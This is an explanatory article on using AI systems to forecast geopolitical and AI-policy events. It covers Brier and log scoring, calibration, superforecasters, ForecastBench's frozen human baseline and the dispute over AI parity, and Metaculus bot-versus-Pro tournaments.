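# Using AI systems to forecast geopolitical and AI-policy events

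## Probability forecasts, how they are scored, and who makes them

Judgmental forecasting means giving numerical probabilities to future events, such as a coup, an election result or the passage of a law, and then checking them against what happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political predictions in the 1980s, and from 2011 the US intelligence community paid for large forecasting tournaments. Researchers have since put the same kind of question to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM forecaster is an LLM, usually combined with search and other software, that gives probabilities for future events. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October 2026 the best specialised LLM forecasters had matched elite human forecasters on one closely watched benchmark, though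 he attaches a long list of caveats.

Forecasters use numbers because words about likelihood are vague. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. In 1961, President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff about the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs thought it had roughly a 30% chance and wrote that it had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy seems to have read the phrase more favorably. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, retell this story and examine the compromise that US intelligence analysts now use, a seven-step scale running from "remote" to "almost certainly". When researchers rounded the estimates of very good forecasters to seven steps, average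 error rose by 6% to 10%, depending on how they drew the steps, which shows that the finer numbers held information.

### From a worry to a question

According to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs in *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a complete forecast states an unambiguous outcome, a likelihood and a timeframe. The phrase "conflict over Taiwan" has none of these. The remedy is to add a deadline and resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event happened.

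Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2023), a question on a public forecasting website, had a deadline of 1 October 2024 and required one death among the military, militia or law enforcement of either China or Taiwan. The 2024 edition raised the threshold to two deaths across both sides together. Where it was unclear whether the people involved were Chinese or Taiwanese forces, an accusation by any UN member state other than China would settle the matter. A crew that mixed militia with apparent civilians counted as forces, and cyberattacks alone did not count. Such clauses help prevent disputes over who forecast correctly after an ambiguous event, such as a collision between a coastguard cutter and a fishing boat of doubtful ownership.

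Both questions closed "No", with final crowd forecasts of 5% and 1%. On the 2025 edition, which has the same criteria and a deadline of 1 October 2026, the crowd forecast was about 16% in January 2026. Part of that gap is due to timing, since the 5% and 1% forecasts were made just before closing, when hardly any time remained for a clash, while the 16% forecast covered almost nine months.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the forecast. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a question by the user casens (2022), *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, stood in November 2025 at 0.4% for 2026 and 10% for 2028, while a related question on a full-scale blockade before 2030 stood at 40%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Chinese security or paramilitary forces take possession of any island* (2022) required 24 consecutive hours of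 control and listed the island groups that counted. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and the event did not occur. A statement such as "forecasters put the Taiwan risk at 10%" therefore tells an official very little without the event and deadline.

Some scenarios, such as rising US-China tension, are too broad to forecast with a single question. In *Future Indices*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, broke this kind of scenario into near-term predictors, chose a measurable quantity for each, and had a crowd forecast the quantities. CSET then compared the forecasts with projections from past data to see where the crowd expected a trend to change.

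### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average over many questions of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always gives 50% scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is the mark of a forecaster with no information. A forecast made with complete certainty scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong. Because the difference is squared, a forecaster needs good grounds to raise an already high probability. Going from 90% to 99% lowers the score by about 0.01 if the event happens and raises it by 0.17 if it does not.

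Papers report Brier scores on two different scales, so readers comparing results need to check which one each paper uses. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. A 75% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.125 on this scale, compared with 0.0625 on the single-term scale, and the worst possible score is 2 instead of 1. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses the single-term version, as does most work on language models.

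A score on one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The Good Judgment Open crowd scored 0.0025 and 0.0001 for its final answers on Taiwan, but a forecaster who answers "1%" to every alarming question would do as well in most years. If a fatal clash had occurred the day before the deadline, the 1% forecast would have received a penalty of 0.98. Average scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A score of 0.10 is excellent for close elections and poor for near-certainties, so Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, or after adjusting for difficulty.

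### Calibration and discrimination

The score depends on two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of events given a 70% probability occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

Suppose three out of ten questions will resolve "yes". Ada knows only that about 30% of similar questions do, so she answers 30% every time. She is perfectly calibrated but has zero discrimination. Her penalty is 0.49 on each of the three "yes" questions and 0.09 on each of the other seven, for an average score of 0.21. Ben studies each case and gives 70% to four questions, three of which resolve "yes", and 10% to the other six, all of which resolve "no". His calibration is about as good as ten questions can show, and his average score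 is 0.082. Nearly all of his advantage over Ada comes from telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Cleo, a third forecaster, separates the cases even better than Ben. She gives 60% to each of the three events that happen and 50% to each of the seven that do not, so she ranks every event above every non-event. Yet she scores 0.223, worse than Ada, because the events she puts at 50% never happen. Her fault is easier to correct than Ada's. Anyone who has seen enough of Cleo's record can read her 60% as "almost certainly" and her 50% as "almost certainly not", but Ada's forecasts are all 30% and can't be turned into a ranking. An official with ten possible crises and staff for three could use Ada's forecasts to estimate how many to expect, but would need Ben's to decide where to send people. Cleo would get a perfect score on the area under the curve, a measure that depends only on the order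 of the forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues note that one of the rival research teams in the intelligence tournaments preferred this measure.

### Why honesty is the best policy

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief, and only by doing so. The Brier score, where lower is better, has this property. Suppose she believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability *r*. Her expected score is 0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*², which simplifies to 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)². This is lowest, at 0.21, when she reports 70%, and it rises as her report moves away from 70% in either direction. Reporting 50% or 90% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

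If the score were the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, it would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% but only 0.30 for forecasting 100%. Logarithmic scores, which Metaculus uses in its tournaments, are also proper, and they penalize near-certain mistakes more heavily. However, a proper score only guarantees that an honest forecast gives the best expected score. A contest that pays only the winner can still tempt people into long shots, because an extreme forecast can improve their chance of finishing first even if it worsens their expected score.

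### The people on the other side of the comparison

Because a Brier score means little by itself, researchers set LLM forecasters against people, and the choice of people matters a great deal.

Subject experts have a worse record than their standing suggests. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* drew on about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, on topics from wars between states to emerging-market growth. In 1988, for example, the specialists had to predict whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Gorbachev. They often had trouble beating simple statistical models, or even chance. Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination separately, and formal statistical models did better than all the human groups, according to Kokotajlo (2019) in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Tetlock and his co-authors have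 since warned against taking this as the limit of human ability. The experts had nothing to compete for and took part only after he promised them anonymity.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research agency, then funded a forecasting contest. From 2011 to 2015, five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on hundreds of questions, from oil prices to leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, who made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. In results that Tetlock and colleagues published in 2014, its best combined forecast had a Brier score 60% lower than the plain average of an untrained control group and 40% lower than the other teams' scores. The project also assigned volunteers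 to different conditions at random, which gives stronger evidence about what improved accuracy than a ranking of teams would. Training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did working in teams or prediction markets. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added another 35%.

Each year the project moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Kokotajlo puts the share who kept that status from one year to the next at roughly 70%, compared with about 2% if results were luck alone, although sceptics had expected their accuracy to fall back towards the average. The 70% figure does imply some decline, whereas Tetlock and colleagues describe none. It is also hard to separate the forecasters' own ability from the effect of working in elite teams. Either way, the gap in accuracy is large. Mellers and colleagues report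 mean Brier scores of 0.189 for untrained individuals, 0.136 for trained teams and 0.093 for superforecasters, apparently on the 0-to-1 scale.

They also state that the project's methods let lay people forecast 30% more accurately than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified material. This claim is widely repeated, often without its context. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market inside the intelligence community, while the project had thousands of volunteers and a finely tuned formula for pooling their forecasts. The result therefore compares two ways of combining forecasts as much as it compares amateurs with professionals.

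Tests of LLM forecasters use human forecasts as benchmarks. The lowest benchmark is the general public, usually the median answer in a survey of people with little or no forecasting experience. The highest in common use is superforecasters, who are expensive to hire. In the ForecastBench figures that Harford quotes, the public scores 62.8 and superforecasters 68.9, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Metaculus pays its own panel of experienced forecasters, the Metaculus Pros, to answer the questions it sets for bots. The crowd forecast, which pools the forecasts of everyone who chose to answer on a site such as Metaculus or Good Judgment Open, falls between the public and the professionals. Market prices are a similar benchmark, but they come from traders with money at stake. A contract on a prediction market such as Polymarket pays a dollar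 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. A model that can see the price can copy it, and because prices move with the news, a fair comparison has to use the price at the moment the model made its forecast.

### How an LLM forecaster works

In the simplest case, a researcher gives a model a question in a single prompt, and the model returns a probability based on what it learned in training. Stronger systems add a scaffold, the software that directs the model's searches, sub-questions, repeated runs and averaging. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes both as versions of one process, in which the system chooses an action, observes the result, updates its notes and repeats these steps until it issues a forecast. With a single prompt, the process has one step, and the only available action is to answer.

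For the Taiwan question with the October 2026 deadline, for example, the system starts from the question, the resolution criteria, the deadline and the current date. The criteria matter from the first step, because a system that works only from the headline may estimate the chance of a war when two deaths in a skirmish would meet the criteria. The system then splits the problem into sub-questions, such as how often Chinese and Taiwanese forces have killed each other in recent decades, what has happened at sea this year, and what exercises are due. It runs searches for each sub-question, reads the results, and often searches again when an article turns up something new.

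Next the model condenses the articles into a summary of evidence, with dates, and uses it to estimate a probability. This stage impresses readers most but also calls for the most caution. Xu and colleagues warn that evidence from news and reports may not improve accuracy at all. A model's written reasoning can also be coherent even when its conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps.

The scaffold then repeats the process, with the same model or several different ones. Suppose five runs produce 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 18%. The mean is 8% and the median is 6%, because the outlier affects the median less. Averaging reduces errors that differ from run to run, but not errors that the runs share, such as those caused by a misleading article that all five found. Pooling different models has some support from an early study cited by Karger and colleagues, in which an ensemble of 12 models rivalled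 human forecasters in a tournament, though on too few questions for a firm conclusion.

The last step is to adjust the probability itself. The Good Judgment Project found that the average of many people's forecasts was often too close to 50%, because each person had different evidence and the group as a whole knew more than the average reflected. It therefore pooled the forecasts as odds and raised the result to a power. With a power of 2, for example, a pooled 70% (odds of 7 to 3) becomes about 84% (odds of 49 to 9). This reasoning applies only partly to five runs of one model, which may all have read the same articles and so have little separate evidence to combine. A builder can instead fit the adjustment to the system's record, as one would with Cleo, by replacing a 70% forecast with the share of its past 70% forecasts that came true. This requires a long record on similar questions.

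### Live tests and backtests

Such a record can come from a live test or a backtest. In a live test, the system makes its forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. In a backtest, the questions have already resolved, and the system is meant to use only information from before some earlier date. A backtest can score a thousand questions in an afternoon, whereas the Taiwan question took a year to produce one data point.

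Testing a model on questions that have already resolved is fast, but it risks leakage, meaning any route by which information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. Researchers try to avoid leakage by choosing questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, the stated end date of its training data. For example, whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023 is a fair test for a model whose data stops in 2022. But Karger and colleagues point out that published cutoffs are estimates, that later stages of training can add newer facts, and that any fixed set of questions goes stale as new models arrive with later cutoffs. They add that developers have a financial incentive to overstate their results. Their own benchmark therefore contains only questions with no known answer on the day the forecasts are due. Scoring has to wait for those questions to resolve, and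 the horizons run from seven days to ten years.

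## ForecastBench: a live benchmark with a superforecaster baseline

Harford's report that the best AI systems have matched elite forecasters is based on scores from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024. Philip Tetlock is the institute's president. The institute compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, so the result depends heavily on how it accounts for the time between them.

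### Two kinds of question

Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Software writes half of them, the "dataset questions", by filling templates with figures from public sources. The sources include ACLED (a database of armed clashes, riots and protests around the world), economic series, share prices and Wikipedia pages. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) gives examples from September 2025. One question asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the previous 360 days. Another asked whether a measure of expected inflation would be higher a year later.

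The other half, the "market questions", come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One from the same month asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of September 2025. A forecaster can do fairly well on the riot question by checking how often a monthly count exceeds its recent average, while the India-Pakistan question requires more judgment about what two governments will do. Each type of question counts for half of the overall score.

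Each dataset question requires separate forecasts at up to eight horizons. The three-year forecasts from the first round can't be scored until July 2027, so all dataset scores so far are based on horizons of a year or less.

The question sets include the latest known value of each quantity, or the market price, from ten days before forecasts are due. AI teams originally got the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which left too little time to answer 1,000 by hand. There are now two main leaderboards. The Baseline board covers plain models without search, other tools, or access to the market price. On the Tournament board, developers may use any scaffold they like. A new system joins the boards 50 days after its first forecast, because the institute found that a reliable estimate takes about that much data. A third, preliminary board scores systems after about ten days, but only on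 dataset questions.

### The people in the baseline

For the 2024 human round, Karger and colleagues drew 200 questions from the larger set. They recruited 500 members of the public through a survey site and Facebook advertisements, and each spent an hour on 20 of the questions. They also recruited 39 superforecasters, who had nine days. Each superforecaster first answered 20 questions alone. About halfway through, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and take on more questions. Each question received about 49 forecasts from the public and about eight from superforecasters, though some received only three from superforecasters. The institute used each group's median forecast.

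The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the public 0.121. The best of 17 language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. The model matched the public overall, but it did better on dataset questions (0.138 against 0.153) and worse on market questions (0.107 against 0.089), even though its prompt included the market price. Without that price, the best model scored 0.136 overall. Adding recent news articles to the prompts did not help.

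### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Current AI systems and the 2024 superforecasters answered entirely different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable.

| | Market price | Forecast | Outcome | Forecaster's Brier score | Market's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, question 1 | 60% | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Panel, question 2 | 50% | 40% | No | 0.16 | 0.25 |
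| Model, question 3 | 10% | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Model, question 4 | 20% | 30% | No | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The panel did better than the market price, and the model did worse. Lower scores are better, and the panel averaged 0.125 on questions where the market price alone would have scored 0.205, a margin of 0.08. The model averaged 0.05, but its questions were nearly settled when it answered them. The market price alone would have scored 0.025 on those questions, beating the model by 0.025.

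ForecastBench builds this comparison into the score, using a rule that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives in full. For each market question, the rule subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, then adds back the market's average score over all the questions, which is 0.115 here. The panel's adjusted score is 0.125 − 0.205 + 0.115 = 0.035 and the model's is 0.05 − 0.025 + 0.115 = 0.14, which reverses their ranking.

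Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from forecasters' scores. It fits a statistical model that gives each forecaster one number for skill and each question one number for difficulty. If an older AI model scores 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.11 on a set from 2025, that suggests the newer set is easier. The institute uses a chain of such models to compare the superforecasters with systems that never answered the same questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledged that the comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was "fully extrapolated" in this way. A model with outdated knowledge would make new questions look harder than they are, so the institute leaves out models more than a year past their training cutoff.

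Some evidence suggests that the adjustment works. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that, in the institute's own simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, against 0.64 for plain Brier scores. However, the adjustment is completely fair only if a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus checked this on 423,396 resolved market forecasts and found that forecasters do better relative to the market when the price is near 50%. The effects nearly cancel for the superforecasters' mix of questions, and correcting for them changes the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. The check covers only the market half of the benchmark, not the dataset half, which uses a chain of intermediate models.

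### The 0 to 100 index

In March 2026 the institute began publishing scores as a Brier Index, equal to 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the average adjusted Brier score. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) explains that readers found squared units hard to grasp and expected higher numbers to be better. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 converts to 70.6 on the index. Someone would get the same score by giving a 70.6% probability to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that did not.

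A forecaster who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that did not would be on the right side of 50% on every question but score 51, so the index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly.

Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question it reduces to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction and published an addendum. Murphy notes that the problem shrinks as the number of questions grows.

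A bigger problem for readers is that a forecaster's index can change without any change in the forecasts, so only scores from the same day are comparable. The superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions in April 2026 and 75.6 in August, on forecasts that they made in July 2024. Dominus traced the drop to the scoring rule. On the 57 of their market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters beat the market's Brier score by 0.0173 on both dates. The rule subtracts that margin from the market's average score over all questions, which rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved. Their adjusted score therefore rose from about 0.039 to 0.060, and their index fell by 4.7 points. Since market questions make up half of the overall score, this is enough to explain the fall in their overall index from 70.9 in April to 68.9 in the autumn.

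### From a clear human lead to a tie

In October 2025 the superforecasters still led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, while GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. The median public forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger fitted a straight line to the best models' scores over time and found an improvement of about 0.016 a year. When they extended the line, it reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026. They compared this with conflicting predictions from the statistician Nate Silver, who had expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two.

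The institute had just opened the Tournament board to outside developers, and by January 2026 two of them shared second place. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe their very different methods in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. xAI gave a preview version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, web search and a programming tool, and averaged eight forecasts. The startup Cassi AI built a longer scaffold that writes sub-questions, retrieves and filters recent articles, gathers forecasts from several models and has another model evaluate the reasoning. If the result differs greatly from the market price, a model reviews it again. This step improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01.

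| Date | Scale | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Projected parity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 round | Brier score | 0.096 | 0.122 | – |
| October 2025 | Adjusted Brier score | 0.081 | 0.101 | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) |
| January 2026 | Adjusted Brier score | 0.085 | 0.102 | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) |
| March 2026 | Brier Index | 70.6 | 67.9 | May 2027 (April 2026 to May 2028) |
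| Autumn 2026 | Brier Index | 68.9 | 68.8 | – |

The projected dates are less precise than they appear. By March the projection on the Brier scale had moved from November 2026 to March 2027, and switching to the index moved it another two months later, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Kučinskas and colleagues caution that the line is based on a few models over about two years. The intervals account for uncertainty about where the line runs, but not for the chance that progress speeds up or slows down.

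Progress came sooner than any of the central estimates. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's latest system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall (p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the superforecasters' favour about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, though scores on these questions may partly reflect the market prices that every entrant sees.

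The institute also counted systems from xAI and Google DeepMind as indistinguishable from superforecasters, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are weaker evidence of parity, because a test may find no difference when it has too little data, and the human sample here is small. The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much toward their overall score as their 521 dataset forecasts. In the April leaderboard that Murphy reproduces, the 95% interval for that overall score ran from 69.2 to 72.7, which is wider than their lead over the best AI system at the time. If the panel had given a 2% chance to one more event that then happened, its raw average on market questions would have risen from 0.083 to about 0.100, though the difficulty adjustment would cancel much of this if the market had given the event a similarly low chance.

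The institute had tested more than 500 entries by August 2026, and luck will also tend to make the best of so many look better than it is. This has already happened on the preliminary board. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that board. The institute thinks this lead is more likely to last, because its analysis found the early rankings fairly stable.

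By autumn the scores were even closer. Harford quotes 68.9 and 68.8, which correspond to Brier scores of about 0.0967 and 0.0973, a difference far too small to detect with a human sample of this size. Ordinary language models without special software scored over 61, slightly below the public's 62.8.

### The dispute over the frozen baseline

The sharpest critic of the parity claim has been Good Judgment, a company that sells professional superforecasters' forecasts to governments, NGOs and businesses. It has an obvious commercial interest in the dispute, but much of its case rests on facts that the institute also publishes. Its main complaint in *Not So Fast* (July 2026) is that the AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from one exercise two years earlier.

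The difficulty adjustment could err in either direction, so an old human score does not automatically favour AI. The old score could still understate human ability. Superforecasters may have improved since 2024, especially by using language models themselves, a possibility that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger raised. The 2024 panel may also have been weaker than a superforecasting team at full strength.

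Good Judgment says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone" and with little chance to update their forecasts. This is overstated, since Karger and colleagues describe a group stage that filled roughly half of the nine days. But the panel's size supports a milder version of the claim. It had about eight forecasters per question, while Good Judgment says that even its simplest commissions use 16 or more, along with structured methods for combining and challenging forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's randomised trials found that teamwork improves accuracy, so a larger panel working in teams throughout would probably have scored better, though nobody has measured by how much on these questions.

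A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that the benchmark is unfair to AI models because it compares a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters, which usually beats most of the group's members. The objection was fair for GPT-4.5 but is weaker for systems that average several runs or several models, as Cassi's and xAI's do.

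Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute values market questions because many require judgment about one-off events, but two of its own examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both can largely be answered from sports and climate databases, much like dataset questions. The sources behind the dataset questions have also been public for two years, so developers can build tools for exactly those sources, which the 2024 superforecasters could not do. Such tools may be useful to a company that wants economic forecasts, but they make the score a poorer guide to how a system would handle a new crisis with little data, which is what Good Judgment says its clients ask about.

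The company's evidence that people still lead is weaker. It reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but calls this a small sample. It also cited Metaculus contests in which professionals led "by a large margin". That was true in 2025, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals' lead in spring and summer 2026 close to zero.

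The institute lists several of the same weaknesses, saying that the extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time, results may shift as more questions resolve, and many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It concludes that the data are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites the same July post for the stronger claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people.

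### What forecasters expected, and what comes next

In February 2026 the institute published a survey that asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. It was the fifth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and others. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

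With the best system only 0.1 points behind by autumn 2026, all three dates look late, though the superforecasters' was the closest. Many respondents doubted that the milestone would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* draws on the full survey report, in which some respondents warned that repeated testing would eventually produce a winner by chance and others that the benchmark favours data-rich topics. One superforecaster instead expected the last stretch to be "brutally hard" for AI because it requires excellent calibration and restraint on unfamiliar questions.

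The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, with updated dataset questions and a new format in which forecasters give quantiles instead of a yes-or-no probability. It does not appear to have published results yet. In October, Harford wrote that the institute was still gathering human forecasts. On 19 November Alexander, who had recently spoken with its staff, still relied on the July finding and mentioned no new human scores. Until new scores are available, the autumn leaderboard compares AI systems with human forecasts more than two years old.

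If people made new forecasts on the same questions as current AI systems, the two could be compared without the long chain of intermediate models, at least for a while. Good Judgment has said that another one-off exercise would only "reset the clock". It wants a continuing public contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts as news arrives, on questions that public and private decision-makers have chosen.

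## Tournaments between bots and professional forecasters

In Metaculus's bot tournaments, AI systems and people answer identical questions in the same week, which avoids ForecastBench's chain of estimates. Metaculus launched the series in July 2024 with more than 300 yes-or-no questions (Metaculus, 2024) and now runs a round every four months under the name FutureEval. Hobbyists, students and companies enter LLM forecasters, which Metaculus calls bots, and compete for $50,000 in prizes per round.

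### The same questions for both sides

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Bots forecast, for example, how many cars Tesla would deliver, what petrol would cost in the US in April, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing. Ten Metaculus Pros answered 99 of the same questions, which Metaculus drew at random from each week's list.

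The Pros had three days per question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots, which answered in the last 90 minutes of the Pros' three days. A bot could therefore have slightly more recent news than a Pro who answered on the first day and didn't update the forecast.

The bots and the Pros are not fully independent of each other. In a 2025 Metaculus survey, 7 of 19 bot makers said their bots looked up forecasts on similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets. The Pros use AI tools in their research, although they told Metaculus that practicing as a team had helped them more.

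Metaculus compares teams rather than individuals. On a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. On a numeric question, each member gives a probability distribution over possible values, and the team's forecast is the average of those distributions. The bot team consists of the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions the Pros did not answer, so that Metaculus doesn't pick bots that were merely lucky on the questions that decide the contest.

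However, nobody could have known in January 2026, when the spring round began, which ten bots would make the team. Only three of them (manticAI, pgodzinai and CumulativeBot) had been on the team in the second quarter of 2025, so an official who relied on the previous year's best bots would have used a rather different team.

### Peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus scores are logarithmic. The head-to-head score for one question is

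100 × ln(*b* / *p*),

where *b* is the probability that the bot team gave to the outcome that occurred and *p* is the probability that the Pro team gave to it. Zero is a draw, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

One spring question was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, and it resolved "yes". If the Pros had forecast 75% and the bots 60%, the bots would have scored 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22.3. If the question had resolved "no", the score would have used the probabilities of "no", 40% for the bots and 25% for the Pros, and the bots would have scored 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = 47.0.

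The peer score extends this comparison to a whole field of forecasters. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If three people give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happens, their peer scores are 49.0, 5.9 and −54.9. The scores on each question add up to zero, so a peer score depends on the strength of the field as well as the forecaster's accuracy, and the same score against bots and against people is not equivalent.

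### Six rounds

| Round | Bot team's average head-to-head score | 95% interval | Typical bot forecast where the Pros gave 70% to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 (implied by p = 0.935) | 70% |

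The last column converts each average score back into a probability, which makes the size of the gap easier to judge.

The bots came no closer to the Pros over the first four rounds. In its analysis of the fourth round, Metaculus suggested this was because the 2025 rounds added numeric and multiple-choice questions, on which the bots did especially badly, and because the Pros had spent a year learning to work as a team. The field of bots probably still improved over this period. One of Metaculus's own bots, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout with only small changes, fell from 4th place to 82nd in a year. Metaculus treats this as weak evidence of improvement, since rankings also shift as entrants come and go.

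The series has no score against the Pros for fall 2025, but by spring 2026 the gap had almost closed. That improvement of 18.8 points is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The further move from −1.25 to −0.26 in summer means very little, since Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for it.

The spring average also combines different results for different kinds of question. The bots led by 3.47 points on numeric questions but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. The numeric lead may come partly from how forecasts are submitted. Bots use a software interface that lets them put sharp spikes of probability on whole numbers, while people have to draw a curve on a screen. Metaculus converts questions where this matters to a fairer format when it notices them. Officials' questions, such as whether a bill will pass or a ceasefire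 will hold, are usually yes-or-no, and the bots were still slightly behind on those. But the yes-or-no figure is based on only 63 questions, and Metaculus puts little weight on the breakdown.

The Pros also had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, which would be very unlikely if each team had an even chance of winning each one. But a team can win most questions without being the better forecaster. Suppose a set of events happens 90% of the time, and one team always forecasts 90% while the other forecasts 95%. The second team wins nine questions out of ten by about 5 points each but loses the tenth by 69, so it finishes behind on average. The average score is the better guide because it doesn't reward overconfidence in this way.

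### Reading "no significant difference"

The result for the last quarter of 2024 was also not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Nobody took it as a sign of parity, and they were right not to, because the confidence interval extended to a Pro lead of almost 19 points and the Pros won the next two rounds easily. The width of the interval shows whether a non-significant result reflects a close contest or too little data.

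The spring 2026 interval is much narrower. At one end, the Pros lead by 4.87 points, meaning the bots typically give 67% where the Pros give 70%. At the other end, the bots lead by 2.37 points and give about 72%. The data are therefore good evidence that the two teams were close on this mix of questions, but they give little evidence about which was ahead.

We can use the same interval to estimate how many questions it would take to settle the matter. It extends 3.62 points on either side of the average. With 99 questions, a 95% interval extends about 1.98 standard errors each way, so the standard error is about 1.82 points. Multiplying by √99 gives the standard deviation of scores across questions, about 18.15 points, which is more than 14 times the gap.

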